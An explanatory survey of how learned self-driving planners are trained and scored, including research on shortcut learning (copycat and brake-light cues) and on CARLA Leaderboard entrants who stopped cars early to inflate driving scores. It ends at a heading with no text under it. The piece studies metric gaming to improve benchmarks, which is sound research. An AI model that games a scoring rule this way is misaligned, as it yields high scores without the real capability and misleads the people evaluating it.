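# How Learned Driving Planners Earn High Benchmark Scores Without Driving Well

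## How driving planners are trained, run and scored

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand. Perception software located the lanes and other road users, prediction software estimated where those road users were heading, and the planner then searched for a safe and comfortable path. Many research groups now train a neural network to plan by copying recorded driving. Some train only the planner, while others train one network to go all the way from camera images to a path, which is known as "end-to-end" driving. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a 1988 network that turned images of the road into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work.

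Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, each of which has a fixed set of traffic scenes and a fixed rule that turns a planner's output into a score. Since 2018, several groups have found planners that earn high scores without driving well.

### Inputs, waypoints and the controller

Benchmarks give planners different inputs. An end-to-end planner gets raw sensor data, meaning camera images and often lidar, a cloud of 3D points from a laser scanner. A planner on nuPlan, a benchmark with recorded drives from four cities, instead gets a detailed lane map and a list of road users with their positions, orientations and speeds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that nuPlan's simulation leaves out misdetections, localisation errors and flaws in the map. A nuPlan score therefore reflects planning and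 gives almost no information about whether the system could detect a pedestrian.

Most planners also receive the state of the ego vehicle, the car that the planner drives. This ego state covers the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and sometimes its steering angle. The planner needs a hint about the route too, because at a junction the same camera image is compatible with turning left, turning right or going straight on. Depending on the benchmark, that hint is a turn command, a point further along the road, or the centreline of the lanes to follow.

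A learned planner usually outputs a list of waypoints, which are positions on the road, each with a time at which the car should reach it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a plan as a series of (x, y) coordinates, and the older alternative, direct control, as a steering angle, a throttle value and a brake value. Guan and colleagues explain that the field moved to waypoints because a steering command alone is hard to interpret or constrain, whereas software can check a path against the edge of the road and the positions of other cars before the car moves.

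A second piece of software, the controller, converts the planner's waypoints into steering and pedal commands. nuPlan's controller, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), works in two stages. First, a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory, computes inputs to keep the car close to the planned points without violent corrections. Then a "bicycle model", a simplified car with one front and one rear wheel, uses those inputs to compute where the car ends up. Planners may submit any sequence of positions, including ones that no car could follow. The controller ensures that the resulting motion is physically possible and, in the benchmark designers' words, serves to "prevent users from cheating".

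The controller affects the results more than its role suggests. Dauner and colleagues observe that nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of an eight-second plan, so the other six seconds have no effect on where the simulated car goes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that waypoints can lie very close to a human's recorded path and still be hard for the controller to follow. Plans that change abruptly from one moment to the next also make the steering unstable, a problem that *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) addresses. Because a good controller can compensate for a weak planner, Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report which controller they used.

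### Imitation learning and compounding error

Most learned planners learn by imitation. The training data consist of pairs: an observation *o* (everything the planner receives at one moment) and a target *y* (what an expert did next). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the procedure as a search for the network settings θ that minimise the average loss over N such pairs,

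$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

where π_θ(o) is the network's own answer and the loss L grows with its distance from the expert's. The expert may be a person, as in nuPlan's 1,282 hours of manual driving, or a program that drives in a simulator. Simulated experts produce data cheaply but have a drawback, which Guan and colleagues discuss. A program with access to the simulator's internal state may react to things that no camera on the car could show, and a camera-based network cannot reliably learn to copy that.

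During training, the network's outputs don't affect its next input, because every example comes from a situation the expert reached. Once the network drives the car itself, a small mistake puts it in a situation the expert never reached, where its training offers little guidance, so its next mistake tends to be larger. Researchers call this compounding error, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) is a standard reference for it.

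*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a simple bound, published by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, on how much worse than the expert an imitating network can perform. If the network departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step, a drive lasts H steps, and each bad step loses at most one point, then the total loss relative to the expert is at most of the order of min{H, εH²}. One factor of H is there because the network can make a mistake at any step, and the other because a car that cannot recover from a mistake may lose points at every remaining step. With ε = 1% and H = 100, the loss would be about one point if each mistake affected only its own step, but the bound allows a loss of all 100 points.

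That is a worst case, and it assumes that the expert's exact action can be predicted, which is more realistic for a few discrete choices than for a continuous steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even when the vehicle itself is stable, although it also offers evidence that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem.

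The classic remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the network drives, an expert labels the states it reaches, and the network is retrained on those examples. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used it to teach a lane-keeping model to take turns in a photorealistic simulator. The share of turns completed rose from 19% to 51% after ordinary training on driving logs, and to 76% after a further stage with DAgger. Leaving out the examples labelled from the model's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 points in that simulator and by 14 and 15 points in two others. Those examples therefore helped, but by less than the rise from 19% to 76% suggests. DAgger also needs a simulator and an available expert, and most driving models still learn from a fixed set of expert data, as *RoG-DAgger* (2026) notes.

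### Open loop and closed loop

Nobody can measure how often each research model would crash on real roads, which would be the ideal way to rank planners. A road test takes a vehicle, a safety driver and a permit, which Yang and colleagues describe as out of reach for most academic groups. The few real-road results in the literature are hard to compare because they come from different cars, sensors and routes. Crashes are also so rare that a week of testing would not separate a good planner from a mediocre one. The field therefore relies on proxies, which are numbers that are easy to compute and should rise and fall with driving ability. There are two main ways to produce a proxy.

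Open-loop evaluation compares the planner's decisions with what a human driver did in a recording. Closed-loop evaluation gives the planner control of the car, nearly always in simulation. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines both and warns that doing well in open-loop evaluation does not necessarily mean doing well in closed-loop evaluation.

An invented example shows why. A car travels at 10 metres per second along a straight, empty lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 1.9 m wide, which leaves 80 cm on either side when the car is centred. Every half second, the planner produces four waypoints covering the next two seconds. Its one flaw is that it places each waypoint 10 cm further left than the one before, starting from the car's current position.

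In an open-loop test, the planner receives the recorded images and ego state and outputs four waypoints, which miss the human's path by 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm. The software records the average error of 25 cm and discards the plan. Half a second later, the recording supplies the next frame, in which the car is in the middle of the lane because that is where the human drove it. The planner makes the same small error again, and after twenty plans the average is still 25 cm. That score looks excellent. The best planner tested in *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) averaged 73 cm over the same two-second horizon, though in much harder scenes.

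In closed loop, the same planner has the same flaw, but nothing puts the car back. After half a second the car is 10 cm left of centre, and the next plan starts from there. After a second it is 20 cm off. At four seconds, 40 m down the road, its left wheels reach the lane marking, and at ten seconds it is 2 m off its line, with more than half its width in the next lane.

The example may understate the drift because it keeps the flaw at 10 cm per step, when a real network would probably get worse as the view became less familiar. It may also overstate the drift, because Gao and colleagues found that most models do steer back after drifting on straight road and that the trouble comes at turns. Inside a junction, they checked how often the point two seconds ahead on the plan of one model, garage, fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path. This happened on 2–3% of frames when they placed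 the car at the recorded positions, and on 12% when the model drove on from the states it had reached by itself. Small errors of direction did more harm than small errors of position. Rotating the car by 4° in one direction at the junction entry made the tested models fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while a 5 cm sideways shift changed almost nothing.

A weak point of closed-loop evaluation is how it simulates other road users. The simplest option is log replay, where they move exactly as they did in the recording. This works until the ego vehicle does something that the human driver didn't. If it brakes earlier, the replayed car behind it cannot react and may hit it. nuPlan therefore offers a second mode with reactive traffic, in which a formula adjusts each simulated car's speed to the gap in front of it, though Karnchanachari and colleagues still replay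 pedestrians and cyclists because their behaviour is hard to model. Once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, there is also no camera image for its new position, so the simulator has to generate one or do without. nuPlan supplies lists of objects instead of images. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, draws its images with a game engine. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates the ego vehicle's view but replays the other road users.

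There is a decent case for open-loop tests because they are cheap to run, repeatable, and use real images and real traffic. Yang and colleagues consider them useful for measuring how well a model fits recorded driving, but the tests cannot measure how well a planner recovers from its own mistakes.

### What the scores count

The usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between where the planner put the car and where the human actually drove it. Papers often call it the L2 error, after the mathematical name for straight-line distance. If ŵ_t is the planned position at time step t, w_t the recorded one and T the number of steps, the average displacement error (ADE) is

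$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{w}_t-w_t\rVert_2 .$$

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. The drifting planner above has an ADE of 0.25 m and an FDE of 0.40 m on every frame.

Displacement error uses one person's drive as the correct answer. A planner that overtakes a parked van two seconds later than the human did can score badly even though it did nothing wrong. A bad plan can also score about as well as a good one. Yang and colleagues describe two plans with similar displacement error, one smooth and the other full of needless hard braking.

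Many papers also report a collision rate. In an open-loop test, this is the share of plans in which the ego vehicle, at its planned positions, would overlap another road user at their recorded position. The other drivers cannot brake in response to the plan. In a closed-loop test, collisions happen in the simulation, and the software can also determine who was at fault.

Closed-loop scores have to combine several such things into one number, and most of them share a general form:

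score = (product of penalties) × (weighted average of graded qualities)

Each graded quality, such as progress along the route, distance from other traffic or comfort, gets a value between 0 and 1. The penalties are for things a driver should not do at all, like causing a crash or leaving the road. Each penalty is a factor that equals 1 if the planner avoided the fault and less if it did not. The average quality is multiplied by these factors, so a drive with an average quality of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5 scores 0.45, and a drive with a penalty of 0 scores 0. Multiplying makes sense because a smooth ride should not make up for hitting someone. But the weights and thresholds are the designers' judgement. In nuPlan, for example, Karnchanachari and colleagues chose to count progress two and a half times as much as comfort.

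The five benchmarks that matter most for what follows combine these ingredients in different ways.

| Benchmark | Year | Data | What the planner sees | Does the planner drive? | Main score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 2020 | Real recordings | Camera and lidar data, ego state | No | Displacement error (L2) and collision rate |
| nuPlan | 2021 | Real recordings, replayed in a simulator | Object lists, map, route, ego state | In two of its three tests | Open-loop score (OLS) and closed-loop score (CLS), each 0–100 |
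| CARLA Leaderboard | 2020 | Simulated | Simulated sensor data, points along the route | Yes | Driving score (DS) |
| Bench2Drive | 2024 | Simulated, in CARLA | Simulated sensor data, points along the route | Yes | Driving score and success rate |
| NAVSIM | 2024 (version 2: 2025) | Real recordings | Recorded sensor data, ego state; version 2 adds pre-rendered views | No, but the software simulates its plan for four seconds | PDMS (version 1), EPDMS (version 2) |

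The two CARLA benchmarks differ mainly in length. Jia and colleagues built Bench2Drive from 220 routes of about 150 m, each with a single difficult situation. Official routes on the second version of the Leaderboard are 7–10 km long and contain many such situations. Success rate is the share of routes that a planner finishes in time and without breaking any rule. The Leaderboard ranks planners by their average driving score over all routes, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

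NAVSIM is hard to classify as open-loop or closed-loop evaluation. The planner looks at one recorded moment and makes a four-second plan, and the software then moves the car along that plan and scores the result for safety, progress and comfort. Yang and colleagues count the first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, because the planner can't respond to where its plan has taken the car. They place version 2, which adds a second round of planning from synthetic views, closer to closed loop. Gao and colleagues are less convinced, because the benchmark's makers rendered those views in advance, near where the human driver was four seconds later, so the planner still never sees a view that its own plan produced.

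## CARLA experiments on prediction error and driving ability, 2018–2020

The drifting car in the previous section was invented, so it doesn't show how often real networks behave that way. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tried to measure this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, computed each network's error against recorded driving, then let it drive and checked how closely the two results agreed.

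### Forty-five steering networks

The expert was a program with exact knowledge of the map and of every other road user. It drove around one of CARLA's two towns at 35 km/h, slowing for turns, and produced 80 hours of data. The networks differed in the amount of this data used for training (from 0.2 hours to all 80), depth, loss function and methods for reducing overfitting. They predicted only the steering angle, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake, so the results cover steering errors but not braking errors.

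For the driving test, each network had to complete 25 trips among other traffic, and the success rate was the share of trips that reached the goal. The main results come from the second town, in weather that the training data did not include. The researchers kept only the better half of the networks, as ranked by open-loop error, and computed the correlation between error and success rate. A correlation of 0 means that the error gives no (linear) information about success, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. (Lower error should go with higher success, so the sign is negative, and the paper gives the size.)

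The usual measure, average squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of 0.39 with driving success, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Two of the networks had the same squared error in the second town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. The researchers also examined a pair with similar errors where one network drove well and the other crashed on every trip. Plotted over time, their steering predictions looked about equally good, except that the crashing network made a large mistake in a turn, which hardly changes an average over thousands of frames.

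They then tried changing the error measure and changing the validation data, meaning the recordings on which they computed the error.

| Open-loop error | Validation data | Correlation with success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Forward camera, with noise added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras, two of them facing 30° to the sides | 0.77 |
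| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames off by more than a set fraction of the true angle | Forward camera | 0.64 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Forward camera | 0.65 |

Changing the data helped most. Side cameras and steering noise produce views that the expert would not normally see, so the error starts to reflect whether the network can get back on course. Changing the measure also helped, because squared error puts so much weight on a few large misses. Two other measures brought no improvement, although they should have according to the drifting-car argument. One weighted each error by the car's speed, and the other summed errors over successive steps so that a steady bias to one side would count for more than random wobble.

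The choice of measure matters because researchers use open-loop error to decide which version of a network to keep. Choosing the network with the lowest squared error identified the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, while choosing by error as a fraction of the steering angle identified it in 10.

These correlations exclude the worse half of the 45 networks. That narrows the range of errors, which usually lowers a correlation, so the link over all 45 may well be stronger. The closed-loop measures also correlated imperfectly with each other. The distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with success rate, the same as the best open-loop figure in the table, and only 0.44 with the average share of the route completed. Codevilla and colleagues concluded that open-loop error, as normally computed, is a poor guide to driving ability, but that better data and measures make it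 a fair one. They expected the weak correlation to carry over to real roads but had no closed-loop evidence from real cars.

A related problem appeared in real dashboard-camera recordings. Three existing networks, which had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right, were correct on 78% to 83% of frames. All three got about 90% on straight driving but only 32%, 49% and 51% on turns, a difference mostly hidden by the overall average.

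### Causal confusion

A network can also have a low prediction error because it has learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both learn to match the recorded driver closely. On the road, B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

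In the recordings, braking whenever the brake light is on is almost always correct, since the light and the braking nearly coincide. But the light is an effect of braking. When planner A drives, no human presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and A never starts to brake. An open-loop test can't reveal this, because a human is still braking in the test recordings. The brake light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what good driving depends on.

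The car was a thought experiment, so de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two standard control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also saw the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on demonstrations held out from training. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra information needed far more demonstrations to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network that saw the number had a lower held-out error but a worse score.

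In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues trained driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks saw the road ahead and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians. Adding the car's own recent path to the sketch lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the expert, from 0.989 to 0.834 on expert driving not used in training. When the networks drove, collisions per 100 m rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but adding the path had the same two effects when the researchers drew the sketch with north at the top.

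De Haan and colleagues' proposed remedy was to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. This worked on their simple tasks, and they left realistic driving to future work. Like DAgger, the method needs more than a recorded dataset.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It argues that researchers had confused causality with covariate shift, the change in a network's inputs once its own actions start to determine them. On this view, the practical answer is to measure and correct for the shift. The paper agrees that de Haan and colleagues would be right if an unobserved factor influenced both the expert's actions and the network's inputs, in which case even unlimited data would not help. Both sides accept that the failures happen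 and that inputs revealing the previous action cause the worst of them.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

In driving, the most visible failure of this kind is a car that stops and then doesn't move again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, named it the inertia problem. (Behaviour cloning is the plain form of imitation learning described in the previous section.)

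Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a car waiting 30 seconds at a red light. The correct action is to stay still in 299 of the 300 frames. A network that receives the car's speed can learn to apply no throttle whenever the speed is zero, and it will be wrong in only one frame. In an open-loop test, the recording then continues with the car moving, and the network is right again. In closed loop, the mistake is permanent because the network applies no throttle and its next input is again a speed of zero.

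The original CARLA benchmark was closed-loop, but its scores could still overstate driving ability because it counted a trip as successful if the car reached its goal, whatever it hit on the way. Codevilla and colleagues used a new CARLA benchmark called NoCrash, which ended the trip at any significant collision. In a new town and new weather, their own network completed 90% of trips among traffic on the old benchmark, but only 56% on NoCrash with regular traffic and 24% with dense traffic.

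They also trained the same network on 10 hours and on 100 hours of expert driving. In the new town and weather with no other traffic, the network completed 91% of trips after training on 10 hours and 55% after training on 100. Almost all of the difference came from trips that ran out of time, which rose from 4% to 42%. Across their experiments, the share of trips that failed because the car sat still increased with the amount of data. They suggest that extra hours of driving mostly add common behaviour, and that the rare informative moments don't increase in proportion.

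In the new town with familiar weather, however, the network trained on 100 hours of data did slightly better than the one trained on 10 (72% against 66%). Retraining an identical network from a different random starting point could also change its success rate in traffic by tens of percentage points. The better results from 10 hours of data are therefore weaker evidence than the repeated finding that stationary cars stay stationary.

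To fix this, they made the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This pushes the image-processing layers to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the colour of a light, and makes the network rely less on the speed input. The change raised success in the empty new town with new weather from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

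### Copycat policies

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general version of the problem, in which a copycat policy repeats the expert's last action. This policy does well on recordings when consecutive expert actions are similar and the network can work out the previous action from what it sees. Driving meets both conditions. People hold the wheel and pedals steady for seconds at a time, and two consecutive images are enough to show whether the car is moving, so hiding the speed input doesn't help much.

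The experiments used six simulated robots and a small network trained to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. On all six, the imitators were more predictable than the expert, though successful imitation should have made them about equally predictable. The imitators that repeated themselves the most tended to perform worst, and some copies of a running robot never took a first step.

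The same group moved to CARLA a year later with *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared a network that saw one image with a network that saw a short history of images, both with the car's speed as an input. On NoCrash with dense traffic, the single-image network completed 43% of trips and the history network 33%, although the single-image network's success rate varied by about 9 points between runs. Without the speed input, the order reversed, with 9% for the single-image network and 26% for the history network. The history does contain information that a driver needs, but the network had an easier way to use it.

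They also give a rough condition for when training will favour the copycat. Let ε be the share of frames on which the expert does something new, such as pulling away when the light turns green, and scale the errors so that a copycat's error is 1 on those frames and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is then ε. Let θ* be the settings of the network that would actually drive best. Training prefers the copycat whenever

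$$\text{MSE}(\theta^{*}) > \varepsilon ,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the recordings. In the traffic-light example ε is 1/300, so a good driver whose average error exceeds about 0.003 loses to a policy that ignores the road. A good driver will always have some error, because human driving is noisy and camera images are hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues admit that the argument is not rigorous, since some other settings might both drive well and fit the recordings better than the copycat.

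Their fix follows from the formula. They trained a tiny network on past actions alone, found the frames where it failed, and gave those frames more weight when training the real planner. With a history of images as input, the planner's success rate rose from 33% to 43% when it also received its speed, and from 26% to 37% when it didn't. In the version with speed, the reweighted planner had a slightly higher average error on held-back recordings than the plain history network, so a ranking by open-loop error would have put the better driver second. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) later estimated that a plain history network in CARLA repeated its previous action and ignored the scene in nearly half of cases, and reduced this to 16% with a different design. Work on the problem has continued, sometimes under the name "latching",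 as in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025).

### Why open-loop scores spread anyway

By about 2020, researchers who worked with simulators generally regarded open-loop error as a weak guide to driving ability. *Self-Supervised Steering Angle Prediction for Vehicle Control Using Visual Odometry* (2021) cites the 2018 study on this point and scores its models in CARLA by the share of time the car stays in its lane. Few researchers concluded that imitation was hopeless. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reports a planner that could drive a real car after its developers added synthetic situations based on the expert's driving and extra penalties for undesirable behaviour. It did not yet match conventional motion planning. The developers also hid the car's past motion at random during training to discourage the planner from copying it.

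Some open-loop scores did track driving ability in CARLA. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors in the same driving system and found that standard detection scores correlated closely with the driving score, with a correlation of 0.85 for the one that nuScenes uses. Detection is a narrower task than planning, and a detector has no previous action to copy.

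CARLA's two towns had 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, with computer-drawn pedestrians, and it was unclear how well a network trained there would handle a real street. Newer datasets, such as nuScenes and one from the self-driving company Waymo, contained real traffic and sensor data, but nobody could drive in them. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), these early benchmarks concentrated on forecasting motion a few seconds ahead and scored it by displacement error. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) says planners were scored the same way because established planning datasets and metrics were lacking, and calls this method unsuitable for judging longer-term planning.

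Open-loop tests were also familiar, since researchers test most computer vision models by their average error on held-out data. The improvements from the 2018 study were harder to transfer to real driving, because a simulated expert can swerve on command to create examples of recovery, which a human can't reasonably do in city traffic.

The use of displacement error spread even though it resembled the measure that had done worst in CARLA, because both average the error over the expert's own drive. On nuScenes, planners could also receive the ego state, which directly reveals the previous action. Researchers showed in 2023 that planners with the ego state and no camera could match camera-based systems on nuScenes. Results from the same year showed that different planners scored best in nuPlan's open-loop and closed-loop tests.

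## Stopping early and steering by route points on the CARLA Leaderboard, 2020–2025

Researchers who kept working in CARLA could watch their planners drive, so a car that stopped and stayed stopped showed up in the score. From 2020 they also had a common test, the CARLA Leaderboard, which runs every submitted planner on the same routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports that average scores there rose from under 20 to over 70 out of 100 in two years, partly because of coordinates that the test software gave the planners. After a harder version of the Leaderboard arrived in 2023, entrants discovered that they could raise their scores by stopping the car early.

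### The driving score

For each route, the driving score (DS) multiplies the percentage of the route completed, R, by an infraction penalty, P. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* the penalty is a product,

$$\text{DS}=R\times P,\qquad P=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where n_j is the number of times the planner committed infraction j and p_j is the factor for that infraction.

| Infraction | Factor |
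| --- | --- |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Taking more than four minutes to get through a traffic situation | 0.70 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

Distance driven off the road earns no credit. The software ends a route early if the car strays more than 30 m from it or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, and the planner keeps the score it has at that point.

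### Why stopping early paid

A planner that completes a 10 km route but hits one vehicle per kilometre has ten collisions and scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6. If the same planner stops after 2 km, it has completed 20% of the route with two collisions and scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2, about twelve times as much.

Suppose a planner's infractions multiply its score by a factor I for every kilometre it drives. If it stops after d kilometres of a route of length L, it scores 100 × (d/L) × I^d, which is highest at d = −1/ln I, or 1.96 km for I = 0.6. This distance doesn't depend on the length of the route, but stopping there raises the score only if the route is longer. That is the case when the penalties over the whole route would multiply to less than 1/e, or about 0.37, as they would after two vehicle collisions.

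Leaderboard 1.0 used the same scoring rule, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, but the rule did less harm there because routes averaged only about 1.7 km. On routes of similar length, the learned planners that Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger compared had average penalties between 0.50 and 0.72, so most of them had little to gain by stopping early. CARLA (2023) closed version 1.0 to new submissions for that year's challenge and moved entrants to Leaderboard 2.0, which has much longer routes and 38 new types of traffic situation. The best score on version 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

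The earliest published analysis of early stopping appears to be by Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. They estimated I at 0.43 for their own planner, TransFuser++ (TF++), which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. To allow for errors in the estimate, they made the car stop after 1.5 km. This entry scored 5.6 and took second place on one track of the 2024 CARLA challenge and first on the other. On a set of public validation routes, the same planner scored 0.96 when it kept going, covering 69% of the distance, and 5.10 when it stopped early, covering 11%. They state that the higher score does not reflect better driving.

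It is less certain how many other entrants stopped early on purpose. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries did so "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than 18.1% of the distance. Low completion is weak evidence of intent, though, since a car that crashes and gets stuck also ends its route early. A version of UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner, completed 1.4% of the validation routes without any stopping rule. CARLA gave better evidence in a notice, though it named no teams. It wrote that participants had "figured out over time" that the best approach was to end the simulation partway, and that this went against the spirit of the competition.

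### Two replacement formulas

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed the Normalized Driving Score, which replaces the penalty for the whole drive with the penalty per kilometre, I. If the planner has driven d kilometres,

$$\text{NDS}=R\times I,\qquad I=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}.$$

A planner with a constant rate of infractions now has the same I wherever it stops, so its score grows in proportion to the distance it covers. The example planner scores 12 after 2 km and 60 if it finishes. Sixty is generous for a drive with ten collisions, so Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every factor by 0.2 in their own tests, which lowers the 60 to 12 and the 12 to 2.4.

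CARLA chose a different fix for version 2.1 of the Leaderboard, introduced in March 2025. In the formula that CARLA now uses, each infraction adds to a sum instead of multiplying the score:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

The coefficient c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.25 for a stop sign, and 0.40 for most other infractions. These are the scores for the planner with one vehicle collision per kilometre:

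| Distance driven | Leaderboard 2.0 | Normalized Driving Score (original factors) | Leaderboard 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 30.0 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 60.0 | 12.5 |

Under version 2.1, this planner always gains by driving on, but the second half of the route adds only 1.4 points. The new formula removes the incentive to stop for planners that make mistakes at a steady rate, including the entries on Leaderboard 2.0. A planner that can predict an infraction can still gain by stopping. If it stops after 9 km without an infraction, it scores 90 points, but if it continues, hits a pedestrian and finishes the route, it scores 50. CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two versions because the change raises scores overall.

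### The target-point shortcut

On Leaderboard 1.0, a planner received the route as a list of coordinates, called target points, spaced 30 m apart on average. Earlier CARLA work had given the route as turn commands such as "turn right at the next junction". Unlike a turn command, a target point also marks the exact centre of the lane.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger investigated why the leading planners completed most of the distance on routes of 1.5 km. They had learned from fixed sets of expert driving, without the extra examples of recovery that usually protect such planners from compounding error, so they should have drifted off course. The researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, a planner that uses camera and lidar data, giving one the next target point and the other only a turn command. They tested both in two towns that were not in the training data and averaged the results over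 three training runs with three evaluations each.

The version with target points completed 84% of the route and never strayed more than 30 m from it. The version with turn commands completed 56% and strayed that far 0.86 times per kilometre. The driving scores were closer, at 39 and 32, and varied by 8 or 9 points between training runs, so the evidence that target points help is much stronger for route-following than for driving as a whole. Giving the version with turn commands extra training images from shifted and rotated positions did not help it complete more of the route (54%).

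When the researchers then forced the car out of its lane, TransFuser and another leading planner, LAV, both planned a path towards the nearest target point. The expert in the training data always drives through the target points, so a network can nearly always match the expert by heading for them, without working out where the lane is. In effect, the car returns to the lane centre at every target point, which resets its accumulated error to zero. The drifting car from the first section would be 60 cm off centre after 30 m, still inside its lane, and a target point there would correct it.

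Steering straight toward the next route point is dangerous when the point is far away. If the point lies beyond a bend, the straight line to it cuts the corner. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger show a night scene in a test town where TransFuser and a third planner, TCP, both planned a path into the opposite lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the surrounding road as a side task, and in this scene the map was quite accurate. The image-processing layers had picked up the shape of the road, but the part of the network that plans the path did not use it.

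A likely reason is that TransFuser averages its image features over the whole scene before planning, which discards information about where things are. The researchers replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which keeps track of position. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects, which in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding the shifted and rotated images cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The planner still received target points but depended on them less.

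Whether following target points counts as cheating is debatable. Following lane centres from a detailed map is normal engineering in many real self-driving cars. But the leading CARLA planners appeared to drive without such a map, and their results depended on coordinates that are always accurate in CARLA but may be inaccurate on real roads, as Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger acknowledge. CARLA's rules for version 2.0 warn entrants not to use the points as their main way to navigate, since they can be hundreds of metres apart.

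The lanes in the 2023 experiments contained no obstacles, so the results don't show what happens when the route points lead through one. Leaderboard 2.0 has roadworks, accidents and parked cars that block the lane, so a planner must leave the given route and return to it. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe how TF++ often fails at this. It waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and passes the roadworks correctly, but once the traffic cones disappear from the camera image it stays in the wrong lane, and often hits an oncoming car. The lidar still detects the cones, so the researchers suspect that the planner relies too much on the camera. The target point doesn't explain this failure, since steering towards the route would have brought the car back. But the failure means that route points don't bring a planner back to the route as reliably on version 2.0 as they did on version 1.0.

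### PDM-Lite, the expert behind the planners

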